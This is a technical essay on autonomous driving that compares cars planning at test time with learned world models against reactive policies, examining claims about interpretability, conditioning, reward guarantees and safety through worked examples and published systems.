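# Planning with a World Model or Reacting: Interpretability, Conditioning and Safety Guarantees in Autonomous Driving

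## Two ways for a self-driving car to choose its next action

A self-driving car has to decide several times a second how hard to brake or accelerate and how far to turn the wheel. Engineers traditionally split this work into separate modules that detect other road users, predict where they will go, plan a path and steer along it. Many research systems now learn the whole process, from sensor data to driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that turned road images into steering commands, through PilotNet, which learned to steer on real roads from human demonstrations, to current systems that output whole trajectories.

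A self-driving car can map the scene in front of it directly to an action, or it can use a learned model to predict what would follow from several possible actions, rate each predicted outcome, and take the action with the best rating. Researchers call the second method planning at test time, meaning while the car is driving rather than during training. Advocates of planning say that it makes the car's decisions easier to understand and direct, and that it guarantees the highest estimated reward. Some conclude that it is also safer.

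### The parked van

A car drives down a street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A van stands at the kerb 20 metres ahead, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. Such hazards are a common concern. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), for example, tests whether large driving models react to crossing pedestrians, standing pedestrians and cars in their path.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position, speed and direction of travel, the lane, the van, and everyone nearby, even the pedestrian behind the van. The car gets only an observation, which leaves out the pedestrian, and that missing information causes most of the difficulty in this scene. An *action* is a command to the vehicle, here an acceleration and a steering angle.

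A *reward* is a number that rates what happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used a simple reward for a scene with one car and one pedestrian, giving −1 for a collision, +1 for reaching the goal, and 0 for the actions in between. Another version added a small penalty for each action, which favors reaching the goal sooner, and changing the size of the penalties changed how the car behaved. According to the paper, a policy trained only to collect reward may not satisfy a separately written specification of what the car must do.

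A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Polydoros and Nalpantidis (2017), in *Survey of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function $\pi(s) = a$, from a state $s$ to an action $a$, or as a probability distribution over actions when chance plays a part. Reinforcement learning, the subject of their survey, is the search for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return over a finite stretch of time is the sum of the rewards along the way:

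$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

A *reactive policy*, usually a neural network, outputs an action or a trajectory without simulating and comparing consequences while it drives. Near the van, the network takes in the camera images and might ease off the accelerator slightly. If its training data contained many human drivers who eased off beside parked vans, it has probably learned to do the same. If it was trained by trial and error in a simulator, it may have learned this from collisions there. Or it may hold its speed because the lane is clear. In each case, the network doesn't compare braking with not braking at that moment, so any caution it shows comes from its training.

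A planner needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens next given the present situation and a candidate action. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, express it as a probability distribution. Leaving out an optional term for language instructions, it is

$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t,\; a_{t:t+H-1})$$

which reads: how likely is each sequence of future states $x$ over the next $H$ steps, given the state now and the actions the machine would take on the way? The dependence on actions is the important part. Hou and colleagues do not count a program as a world model merely because it generates plausible videos of the future. A model that produces convincing footage of a pedestrian stepping out, and the same footage whether or not the car brakes, is useless to a planner.

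A *rollout* is one predicted future, produced by applying the model step after step. Its *horizon* is the number of steps or seconds it covers. A hand-written or learned *scorer* then rates the rollout.

In an invented example, the scorer gives 1 point for getting past the van and −1 for hitting someone, and takes off 0.05 for each second the manoeuvre lasts. The stretch is 30 metres long, so the car needs 3 seconds at its present speed and about 6 if it slows to 5 metres per second. The planner runs the world model many times for each option. When the imagined car holds its speed, it hits a pedestrian in one rollout out of ten, and the average score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.65. When it slows, it can stop in time in every rollout, and the score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the planner chooses to slow down.

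The planner could choose to slow down only because it looked far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second, neither candidate plan brings the car as far as the van, so no rollout contains a collision and slowing offers no advantage. Planners usually use *model-predictive control* (MPC), in which the car executes only the first part of the chosen plan and then plans again from new observations. If a pedestrian does appear, the next round of rollouts includes them.

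Some systems combine the two methods. In *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025), a learned policy generates several rollouts, a function scores each for collisions and acceleration, and the car executes only the current action of the best one before replanning. This is test-time planning because the system compares consequences while the car drives, even though a policy proposed every candidate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a similar hybrid that rolls out a trained policy's most likely actions and scores the results. On one benchmark the simulator ran too slowly for this, so the researchers skipped the rollouts and used the policy's most likely action. The same kind of network can therefore be used as part of a planner or drive reactively on its own.

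### What a world model can be for

Developers use world models in three ways, so knowing that a car "uses a world model" is not enough to tell whether it plans or reacts.

Planning while driving is the use in the van example. The model runs on board, and its rollouts determine the next action.

A world model can also stand in for the road during training. The policy learns from imagined transitions as well as real ones, and afterwards it drives by reacting. Researchers call this Dyna-style learning, after an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991. Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dream to Drive* that MPC requires heavy computation at test time, while Dyna-style methods are light because a reactive policy does the driving. A policy trained this way may have encountered ten thousand imagined pedestrians behind vans, but when it brakes beside a real van, engineers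 have no rollout from that moment to inspect.

Developers also use world models for testing. They let a finished policy drive inside the model, make the pedestrian step out at many different moments, and count the collisions. This is a *closed-loop test*, in which the car's actions change what it meets next. An open-loop test takes less work and compares the policy's output with a recorded human trajectory, but Guan and colleagues argue that this comparison often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Developers can run closed-loop tests on both planners and reactive policies in a learned simulator, so this use doesn't affect how the car chooses its actions.

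The advantages that advocates claim for planning apply when the car uses a world model on board to choose its actions. A reactive policy does not automatically gain them when its developers train or test it with a world model.

### The claim and its sources

The introduction to *Dream to Drive*, a February 2025 preprint by Nachkov and colleagues, argues for planning. Reactive policies, they write, associate an action with each observation "without providing any guarantee for their expected performance", while model-based methods plan at test time, which "guarantees to maximize the estimated reward". They add that model-based methods are generally considered more interpretable, because they simulate the world's dynamics, and that they are easier to *condition*, or steer at test time with a goal, rule or preference, without retraining. They think this makes the methods potentially safer.

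In the van example, the planner is guaranteed to maximise only its estimated reward, which is an average over its own rollouts. Suppose its training data contained few pedestrians behind vans, so that in its world model the car hits someone in only one rollout out of fifty when it holds its speed. Holding speed now scores 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.81 and slowing still scores 0.70, so the car holds its speed, even though real pedestrians step out as often as before.

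The comparison also involves two different quantities. Nachkov and colleagues say reactive policies lack a guarantee about expected performance on the road, but the guarantee they attribute to planners is about a score inside a model. Even a perfect estimate of that score would be only as good as the reward behind it. In their own system, the standard reward is the negative distance between the car's next state and the one a human driver reached in the recording, so a high estimated reward means the model expects the car to stay close to the human's track. This reward does not include collisions, which a separate term penalises in training.

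Their references give the claim limited support. For planning at test time, they cite the survey by Polydoros and Nalpantidis, which introduces model-based learning mainly as a way to optimise a policy on a model before applying it to the physical robot. The survey does include at least one method that plans trajectories in real time and stores no policy. But the advantages it lists for model-based methods are fewer interactions between robot and environment and faster convergence to a good solution, not a guarantee about reward. The main disadvantage it lists is that these methods depend heavily on the model's accuracy.

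The reference for "potentially safer" is a 2016 article by Chris Ostafew, Angela Schoellig and Timothy Barfoot on robust MPC for outdoor robots that follow a path. Robust MPC is a form of planning that allows for errors in the model, which an ordinary learned planner need not do. An outdoor robot on a set path is also quite different from a car among pedestrians. The remark about interpretability has no separate reference.

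*Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, omits the preprint's passage about the guarantee. It keeps only the milder claims that planning goes beyond simple reactive decision-making because the agent has to imagine an action's outcome, and that this could lead to safer choices. The preprint's stronger wording still deserves a close look because it makes explicit an assumption behind many arguments for planning.

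### Who believes it

Many researchers share the broader view. Control engineers have relied on predictive models since the 1970s. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a 2022 position paper for machines that plan with a learned world model. Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, a companion paper from the Sofia group, that planning lets an agent "safely refine its actions" before it executes them. In a survey of robots in general, Hou and colleagues judge that purely reactive policies still struggle with long tasks and with small errors that compound.

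Doubts about search come mainly from the builders of large reactive driving policies, who argue that if training already gives the network enough foresight, searching while driving adds little. A result in *DriveZero* (2026) fits that argument. Adding test-time search to a policy trained by reinforcement learning raised its average score across six evaluations from 93.01 to 93.57. But that policy had limited room to improve, so the small gain does not show that search would add little to a weaker one. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a rule-based planner did better in routine driving and a learned policy did better in interactive scenes, and the paper calls the two approaches "complementary rather than competing".

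The claim bundles together four questions, and they can have different answers:

- Interpretability: when the car slows beside the van, do its rollouts explain why, or could someone look at them and still misunderstand the decision?
- Conditioning: can an operator tell the car to leave more room beside parked vehicles and get that behaviour without retraining, and could a reactive policy accept the same instruction?
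- Reward: what does a promise to maximise an estimate say about the reward that the car will actually get?
- Safety: does planning make it less likely that the car hits the pedestrian, and what would have to be true of the model for anyone to guarantee it?

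## How a car plans with a learned model while it drives

*Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes RaWMPC, a system in which learned networks make all the predictions and a short hand-written formula does the scoring. This separation makes RaWMPC a convenient example of the planning loop.

### The loop, step by step

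RaWMPC starts from the images of several cameras and the car's own speed and position. A vision network turns the images into 512 vectors, half from the front view and half from a bird's-eye view of the street, and a small network adds four more for the car's own motion. The world model receives the last five steps, because one moment's images leave too much out. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the general case as an encoder that infers the state $s_t$ from all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far:

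$$s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

The latest image doesn't show a pedestrian who walked behind the van a moment ago, but earlier images in the history do. If someone has stood behind the van all along, none of the images show them, so the encoder can at best reflect that vans sometimes hide people.

The planner next needs candidate sequences of ten commands, each of which sets steering between −1 and 1, and throttle and brake between 0 and 1. Even with only five settings per control, there are about $10^{21}$ possible sequences, so no planner can try them all. RaWMPC uses a separate network to propose ten sequences. The car drives the best of those ten, even if all of them are poor.

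The world model then rolls out each candidate. It predicts the next state from the history and the candidate's first command, adds that prediction to the history, and predicts the state after that, ten times over:

$$p(\hat s_{t+1:t+H} \mid s_{1:t}, a) = \prod_{k=1}^{H} p(\hat s_{t+k} \mid s_{1:t},\, \hat s_{t+1:t+k-1},\, a_{1:t+k-1})$$

From the second step on, the model works partly from its own output, so an early mistake feeds into everything after it.

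The predicted states are vectors that people can't read directly, so three decoders translate them. The first labels regions of the scene as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, the second gives the car's future speed and position, and the third estimates the probability of traffic events such as a collision. The event decoder also uses the labelling decoder's attention pattern, so its estimate of a vehicle collision depends more on the parts of the scene that contain vehicles.

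The scorer condenses all this into one cost per candidate:

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \eta_k \Big( -D_k + \sum_{j} \lambda_j E_{k,j} \Big), \qquad \eta_k = \max(2^{\,1-k},\, 1/8)$$

Here the progress $D_k$ is how much closer the car gets to its target during step $k$, and $E_{k,j}$ is the predicted probability of event $j$ at that step. The weight $\lambda_j$ is 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for violating a traffic sign and 30 for a collision. A collision predicted with probability 1 therefore cancels out 30 units of progress at the same step. Sun and colleagues list a single weight for all collisions, whether the car hits a pedestrian or a parked car.

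The step weights $\eta_k$ are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the first three steps and 1/8 for every later step. They shrink because distant predictions are less certain, but they stop at 1/8 so that the end of the plan still counts. The first step's weight of 1 is more than the combined weight of steps four to ten, which is 0.875.

The car takes the candidate with the lowest cost. In one scene that Sun and colleagues show, a pedestrian crosses ahead. Going straight leads to a predicted collision with the pedestrian, and swerving left leads to one with an oncoming vehicle. Swerving right takes the car onto the pavement. In the two remaining candidates, the car either brakes at once or rolls on briefly before stopping. Both stop short of the pedestrian, and the car picks the second, which gets further.

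Designers can choose how much of the winning plan the car executes before it plans again. In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov and colleagues replan at every step. The planner in their companion paper on path planning, DSS (Differentiable Simulation for Search), can execute several actions before it replans. Nachkov and colleagues calculate that with ten steps a second and a new plan every third step, the car may take up to 0.3 seconds to respond to something new. At 10 metres per second, it travels 3 metres in that time.

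Replanning also reduces the effect of model errors. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) says that replanning, together with a term that keeps the plan from becoming too definite, stops the controller from relying too heavily on its current estimate of the cost. Replanning helps only if the new observation reveals the error while the car can still respond to it.

### One decision beside the van

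Suppose the car is within 10 metres of the parked van, still travelling at 10 metres per second, and its cameras have just detected movement at the van's front corner. The planner compares two candidate plans over three half-second steps. The progress figures and probabilities below are invented, but the weights come from RaWMPC. Progress is measured in metres, and collision is the only event considered.

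| Step | Weight | Keep speed: progress, collision probability | Weighted cost | Brake: progress, collision probability | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 m, 0 | −5.00 | 4 m, 0 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 m, 0.05 | −1.75 | 2 m, 0.01 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5 m, 0.60 | +3.25 | 0 m, 0.02 | +0.15 |
| Total | | | **−3.5** | | **−4.7** |

The entry for the third step of keeping speed, for example, is 3.25. Five metres of progress count as −5 and a 60% chance of collision counts as 0.60 × 30 = 18. These add up to 13, and a quarter of that is 3.25. Braking has the lower total, so the car brakes.

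The car brakes only if the model puts the chance of a collision in the third step above 44%. At 40%, the total for keeping speed would be −5.0 and the car would drive on. With equal weights on all three steps, the threshold would be 28%, so discounting distant steps makes the car accept considerably more risk. Replanning would normally reduce this effect, because half a second later the danger is one step nearer and counts double. But by then the car is 5 metres from the van, and the braking in the table needs about 6 metres to stop it.

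RaWMPC itself predicts ten steps ahead, and any later steps in which the predicted danger persists add to the cost. The example still shows that the planner's caution comes from a few numbers that somebody chose.

### Three ways to search

Comparing ten proposals and taking the best is a very simple search. Most planners use the results of early rollouts to find better candidates.

The *cross-entropy method* does this by repeated sampling. The planner begins with a rough guess, say "hold speed", and draws a few hundred action sequences from a bell curve around it. It rolls them all out and keeps the cheapest few, the elite set $E_i$. It then moves the centre $\mu$ of the curve to the average of the elites, sets the width $\sigma$ to their spread, and samples again:

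$$\mu_{i+1} = \text{mean}(E_i), \qquad \sigma_{i+1} = \max\{\text{sd}(E_i),\, \sigma_{\min}\}$$

The minimum width $\sigma_{\min}$ stops the curve from collapsing onto a single plan too early. In one experiment in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026), the planner ran four rounds of 256 candidates and kept 32 each time. For the car beside the van, the first round would contain mostly gentle changes of speed. The candidates that slowed down most would score best, so the second round would centre on moderate braking, and after a few rounds the planner would be sampling hard stops.

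The world model thus both rates the final plan and determines where the planner searches next. To test how much the second role matters, Cai and colleagues changed only the first elite set in searches for two simulated walking robots. They replaced the sequences that the model rated best with those that did best in the simulator, then let the search continue with the unchanged model. The final plan did better in the simulator in all 12 test cases. A car could not do this, because it would have to know the real outcomes in advance, but the result shows that one early error in the model's ratings can keep a search away from good plans that the same model would have rated highly.

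*Model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI, throws less away. As *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) describes it, the controller starts from the control sequence it has already planned, adds random noise to make many variants, and updates the plan from their results. Every variant contributes, with a weight that falls off exponentially with its cost:

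$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-C_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-C_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the best variants dominate the blend. With $\tau = 1$, the plan to keep speed beside the van gets a weight of 0.23 and the plan to brake gets 0.77. If braking means a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the blended command is a deceleration of about 6, which would stop the car in roughly 8 metres. With $\tau = 0.1$, the blend is almost entirely braking. The rollouts don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) reports smooth driving at low and medium speeds, as well as manoeuvres at the limit of tyre grip.

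If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right score equally well, averaging the two steers the car straight into the obstacle, and no rollout has tested that average. In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov and colleagues write that the car averages the first actions of the best few trajectories, but their pseudocode executes the first action of the single best one. The two rules hardly differ on an open road.

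The remaining method is *gradient descent*, which needs a differentiable model, one in which a small change of action produces a small, computable change in the outcome. The planner can then calculate how the cost would change if the car braked slightly harder, and adjust the brake in the direction that lowers it. DSS combines this with MPPI-style weighting. It rolls out $K$ futures, computes for each the slope $g_k$ of the cost with respect to the first action $a_k$, takes one step of size $\eta$ downhill, and averages the results:

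$$a = \sum_{k} w_k \,(a_k - \eta\, g_k)$$

The predictions in DSS are only partly learned. A hand-written simulator, Waymax, computes how vehicles move, and a learned policy supplies the actions of everyone on the road. Waymax's check for whether two vehicles overlap returns only yes or no, which provides no useful gradient. Nachkov and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate the likelihood of a collision, which varies smoothly.

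Gradient-based planning is efficient where it works, but it searches only near the current plan, and gradients can mislead where the dynamics change abruptly, as when one object hits another. It had also performed worse than other methods in practice. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to training a world model to predict the next state and then using it to find good actions. With extra synthetic training data to close the gap between training and use, gradient planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method on object-handling and navigation tasks in a tenth of the time.

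Cai and colleagues compared gradient steps with drawing more samples for the same amount of planning computation, counting one gradient calculation as three rollouts. They tested 52 trained models for simulated robots. On the ten where the model had predicted large improvements from gradients, the average return rose by 67.8 points on tasks with a maximum of about 1,000. On the other 42, the average gain was 0.2 points. The best search method evidently depends on the task, and none of these tasks involved traffic.

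All three methods are limited in the same way because better search reduces only search error, in which the planner misses a plan that its own model would have rated higher. Cai and colleagues distinguish this from ranking error, in which the model prefers a plan that does worse in reality.

### Cases on the border

DSS can react or plan, depending on its settings. With one rollout, one step and a gradient step size of zero, the program outputs whatever its trained policy suggests, and Nachkov and colleagues call that setting a reactive agent. If the step size is positive, they call it "reactive with gradients". That name is a little odd, because the car now predicts an outcome and changes its action in response, which is most of what a planner does. A workable test for planning is whether the car, while driving, predicts what would follow from an action and uses that prediction to choose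 what to do.

A network can receive the scene and a fixed list of a thousand trajectories and score each one. The car then drives the trajectory with the highest score. The network is reacting rather than planning, even though it compares candidates, because it never predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. It has learned which shapes of trajectory tend to go badly in which kinds of scene. The deep Q-network, a classic reinforcement learning method, works in much the same way. It estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Nachkov and colleagues class it as reactive, which is correct by the test above.

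The network's score for an action takes consequences into account in the sense that training compressed many past outcomes into one number. The score alone is not enough to tell whether "keep speed" scored badly because of a pedestrian or because of the speed limit. Like a planner, the network picks the option with the highest estimated value on its list, so a car can maximise an estimated reward without planning or a world model.

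A policy trained inside a world model is an easier case because it only reacts while driving, but it may drive less well. Sun and colleagues got a driving score of 88.31 when they planned with a learned world model, and 73.58 when they instead used the model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. This is a single comparison by the planner's designers, and a better training method might narrow the gap.

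A network that seems to plan even though no one built a planner into it is much harder to classify. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error and has no separate world model. For them to call it a planner, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

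To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction in which a box would next leave each square. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network appeared to abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. The routes improved when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move.

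The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go. When they made this change in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. For the routes of boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The arrows therefore help to produce the moves rather than only correlating with them.

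*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain channels of the network's memory store future moves, square by square. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved puzzles dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The connections between the channels encode where a push in each direction leads, so they form part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and delete it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

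This internal planner also learned its scorer during training. The player received a small penalty for every step in training, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the stored values do not measure the number of steps. The planner still usually chooses short routes because they connect box and target sooner.

This network predicts and chooses, so by that test it plans, at least in part, but it would be rash to assume the same of a driving network. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which made the plans easier to find and perhaps easier to learn. A street has none of these features. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Still, their finding means that calling a driving network "reactive" describes how engineers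 built it and is only a presumption about what goes on inside.

### The same driving without the search

Engineers can also run a planner in advance. For simple systems, they can use explicit MPC, which means solving the planning problem for every possible state and storing the answers as a rule that the machine looks up. A camera-driven car has too many possible states for this, but a network can learn to imitate the planner's choices.

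RaWMPC contains something close to this. To train the proposal network, Sun and colleagues had the world model rate 50 random action sequences in each situation, then taught the network to produce sequences like the best-rated and unlike the five worst-rated. When the network drove alone, without rollouts or selection, the driving score fell from 88.31 to 61.35. But the network was designed to supply candidates for the planner, so this result is weak evidence of how well a network trained to replace the planner could drive.

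Suppose a car that looks up its commands copies a planning car perfectly, so both issue the same command in every situation. They then have the same crashes, journey times, ride smoothness and reward, since these are properties of behaviour. A road test that measures only behaviour can't distinguish the two cars. A proof that the planning car always stops in time for a pedestrian under certain conditions also covers its copy.

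Other properties come from the planning procedure itself. Unlike its copy, the planning car produces rollouts that an engineer can record at the moment of the decision. It can also use more computation on a difficult scene, and people can edit its scorer. In the example beside the van, with a 40% chance of collision in the third step, both cars drive on. If an engineer raises the collision weight from 30 to 60, the planning car brakes at its next decision, but the copy needs a new table to change its behavior.

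Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward does not belong clearly to either group, because the copy, which looks up its actions in a table, also takes the action the model rated best, even though nothing in the car calculates ratings. This holds as long as the model and the scorer have not changed since the engineers filled in the table.

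## Whether an imagined future explains a decision

When a planning car brakes beside the van, engineers can record the action sequences it compared, the outcome it predicted for each, and the costs. This record is the basis for calling planners more interpretable. Sun and colleagues make this case for RaWMPC, and argue that a policy trained by imitation offers limited insight because it outputs one action without comparing alternatives.

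"Interpretable" can mean several things here. It can mean that people can find out why the car braked rather than taking another option it had considered (*choice*), why the model predicted that a pedestrian would step out (*prediction*), or, before the car gets there, what it will do at the next van (*anticipation*). A passenger or a regulator may care more about anticipation.

The record mostly helps explain the choice. It does little to explain the prediction, because the world model is itself a neural network, and nobody can follow how its weights turn five past observations into a predicted pedestrian on the road. Anticipating what the system will do in other situations also requires more than the record of one decision.

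The argument that planning makes a car interpretable has four premises:

- The choice follows from the candidates, the predicted outcomes and the costs.
- People can read these.
- What people read is what produced the action.
- Reading it helps someone do a job, such as an engineer fixing a fault, an investigator studying a crash or a regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road.

### Why one option won

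An engineer can derive RaWMPC's choice from the record with simple arithmetic and so explain it precisely. In the earlier example with the van, the calculation shows that the car braked because the predicted chance of a collision in the third step was above 44%.

Such an explanation may do little to help people predict what the car will do. By the same arithmetic, the car keeps its speed at 43% and brakes at 45%, and no learned predictor of pedestrians is accurate to one percentage point. Two scenes that look identical to a passenger can therefore lead to opposite actions, even though an engineer could explain each action correctly afterwards.

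Near-ties also occur when the candidates are almost the same. In *Dream to Drive*, a trained policy proposes the candidates, and Nachkov and colleagues note that they differ little because the policy is confident. The planner normally prefers the candidate that the model predicts will stay closest to the human driver's recorded track, and the car's average distance from that track was 1.8136 metres. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that the planner preferred the candidate with the worst predicted result, the distance was 1.8247 metres, about one centimetre more. An action's predicted reward therefore explains why the planner selected it, but the car would have driven almost the same way if the planner had selected another candidate. The policy accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, and comparing rollouts doesn't explain the policy. In RaWMPC, by contrast, the car drove much worse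 without the selection step.

### The option nobody proposed

Suppose the car brakes too late and hits the pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't evaluate a swerve. RaWMPC's proposal network generates its ten candidates partly from random numbers, so a swerve may have been missing by chance. Or training may have made the network less likely to propose one, because it learned to avoid the kinds of action sequence that the world model had rated worst. The list of ten candidates doesn't show which of these happened.

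*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can lose options in another way. A first network gives a rough safety score to each trajectory in a fixed set of typical ones, and the world model predicts futures only for those that score best. If the first network discards a swerve, engineers will find a rough score for it but no predicted future.

Planning does let engineers investigate. If they have stored the inputs and the model version, they can add the swerve to the candidates afterwards and compute the cost the planner assigns it. If the cost is low, the proposal network left out an option the planner would have taken. If it is high, the planner would have rejected the swerve anyway, and the engineers have to check the prediction and the cost weights. They can't run this check on a reactive policy that outputs a single trajectory, because it has no predictions or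 costs to inspect.

### What people can look at

The decoders that turn a world model's predictions into something readable can make mistakes of their own.

Predicted video is the easiest kind of imagined future to read. *Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) presented Drive-WM, an early driving planner that generated video for the cameras around the car. It produced a short video of what would follow each of three manoeuvres (going straight, turning left and turning right). An object detector and a network that identifies road layouts then processed each video as if it were real footage. Drive-WM scored each manoeuvre, rewarding distance from other road users and the kerb, and keeping to the lane.

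A person can watch the same film, but the score depends on what the two networks detect in it. The viewer might clearly see a pedestrian whom the detector missed, and be puzzled that the car drove on. Both networks were less accurate on generated footage. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the detector reached 37.78 on real footage and 20.66 on generated footage, while the layout reader dropped from 59.30 to 37.68. In that test, Wang and colleagues gave the video generator the positions of the vehicles and lanes in every frame, information that isn't available for future frames during planning.

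In RaWMPC, a person can look at a coloured map of the predicted scene and at the event probabilities, but the cost function uses only the probabilities. Separate decoders produce the map and the probabilities from the same vector, and they can disagree, so the map could show a free road while the predicted probability of a collision is high.

Sun and colleagues measured how often the event predictions were right. The decoder caught 99% of pedestrian collisions, but only 52% of its pedestrian warnings were correct. It caught 84% of collisions with vehicles, and 62% of those warnings were correct. Sun and colleagues also report 96% accuracy for pedestrian collisions, but a decoder that never warned of one would have scored about the same, because the figures together imply that such collisions made up only about 4% of the test cases. They argue that false alarms can be preferable to missed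 hazards, which is reasonable for safety. But with so many false alarms, a predicted pedestrian collision in the record may be the true reason the car stopped and still be a poor guide to whether anyone was in danger.

SafeDrive's predictions are more specific. For each candidate trajectory $j$, the system estimates the probability $p_{i,j}(h)$ that the car avoids a collision with road user $i$ at step $h$, and multiplies all these probabilities together:

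$$P_j = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{h=1}^{H} p_{i,j}(h)$$

If one factor in the product is very low, an engineer can see which road user the system predicted the car would hit, and when. This works less well in a crowd. With 20 road users, eight steps and a 0.999 probability of no collision in every case, the product is only 0.85, and no single road user or step accounts for the drop. The final score also includes a small network's rating of how closely the trajectory resembles human driving. An engineer can see that a trajectory won on this rating, but not why the network rated it highly.

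Nachkov and colleagues predict the car's own motion as changes in position and heading. In a simulator, the average distance between the imagined path and the simulated one was 0.17 metres for predictions 0.5 seconds ahead, 0.35 metres for 1 second and 0.55 metres for 1.5 seconds. These errors are small, since a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 15 metres in 1.5 seconds. But in the scene beside the van, the car's own motion is the easy part to predict, and even a perfect forecast of it doesn't show whether a pedestrian will be in the way.

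The planner also does not use this predicted path to make its choice, because a separate output of the model predicts the reward. In the planning experiments, each rollout covered a single step of a tenth of a second, while the predicted path an engineer might inspect is one second long.

In one variant, the planner does choose actions using a number that an engineer can interpret directly. The model estimates how far the car would have to be from its present position for the proposed action to be right, and the planner prefers actions for which this distance is small. For example, the estimate might show that the car is two metres behind where it should be. The car stayed about as close to the human track as with the usual reward, but this is weak support for the new score because even reversing the reward changed the result by only a centimetre.

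| System | What a person can read | What decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-WM | Generated video | Objects and lanes that other networks find in the video |
| RaWMPC | Map of the scene, event probabilities, the car's speed and position | Event probabilities and progress |
| SafeDrive | Collision risk for each road user and moment | These risks, combined with other learned ratings |
| Nachkov and colleagues | The car's predicted path | A separately predicted reward |

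### When an explanation is faithful

A *faithful* explanation names what produced the decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two standards of faithfulness. *Behavioural* faithfulness requires the explanation to fit the scene and the action, which an observer can see. *Mechanistic* faithfulness is stricter and requires the action to depend on the explanation, so that changing the explanation changes the action accordingly. They developed these standards for driving models that write out reasons, but both also apply to planners.

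RaWMPC's event probabilities meet the mechanistic standard by design. If an engineer raises the probability of a collision, the cost rises by a known amount, and a large enough rise changes the choice. The coloured map does not meet the standard, because repainting the finished map leaves every cost unchanged. Drive-WM's video partly meets it, because a pedestrian painted into the video changes the score only if the detector finds them. When a planner blends several candidates into one command, as MPPI does, none of the recorded rollouts shows the action the car took.

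A faithful explanation can still describe a future that never happens. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van and every rollout shows an empty road, the car holds its speed because of that prediction. An investigator can learn from the rollouts why the car drove on, but still has to find out why the model predicted an empty road. Reviewers who look at such rollouts before a crash may even find them reassuring, because an incorrect prediction of an empty road looks the same as a correct one.

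### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some reactive policies produce explanations that are easier to read than a list of costs. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and text and outputs words and a trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes a sentence that connects a manoeuvre to its cause, such as stopping to yield to a pedestrian on a crossing. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of this reasoning by 45% and its consistency with the car's action by 37%. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and another large model graded the quality.

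A model's written reasons for a decision may not determine the trajectory it produces. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that generates the trajectory has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's past motion and the written reasons. It could compute the trajectory from the images without using the written reasons.

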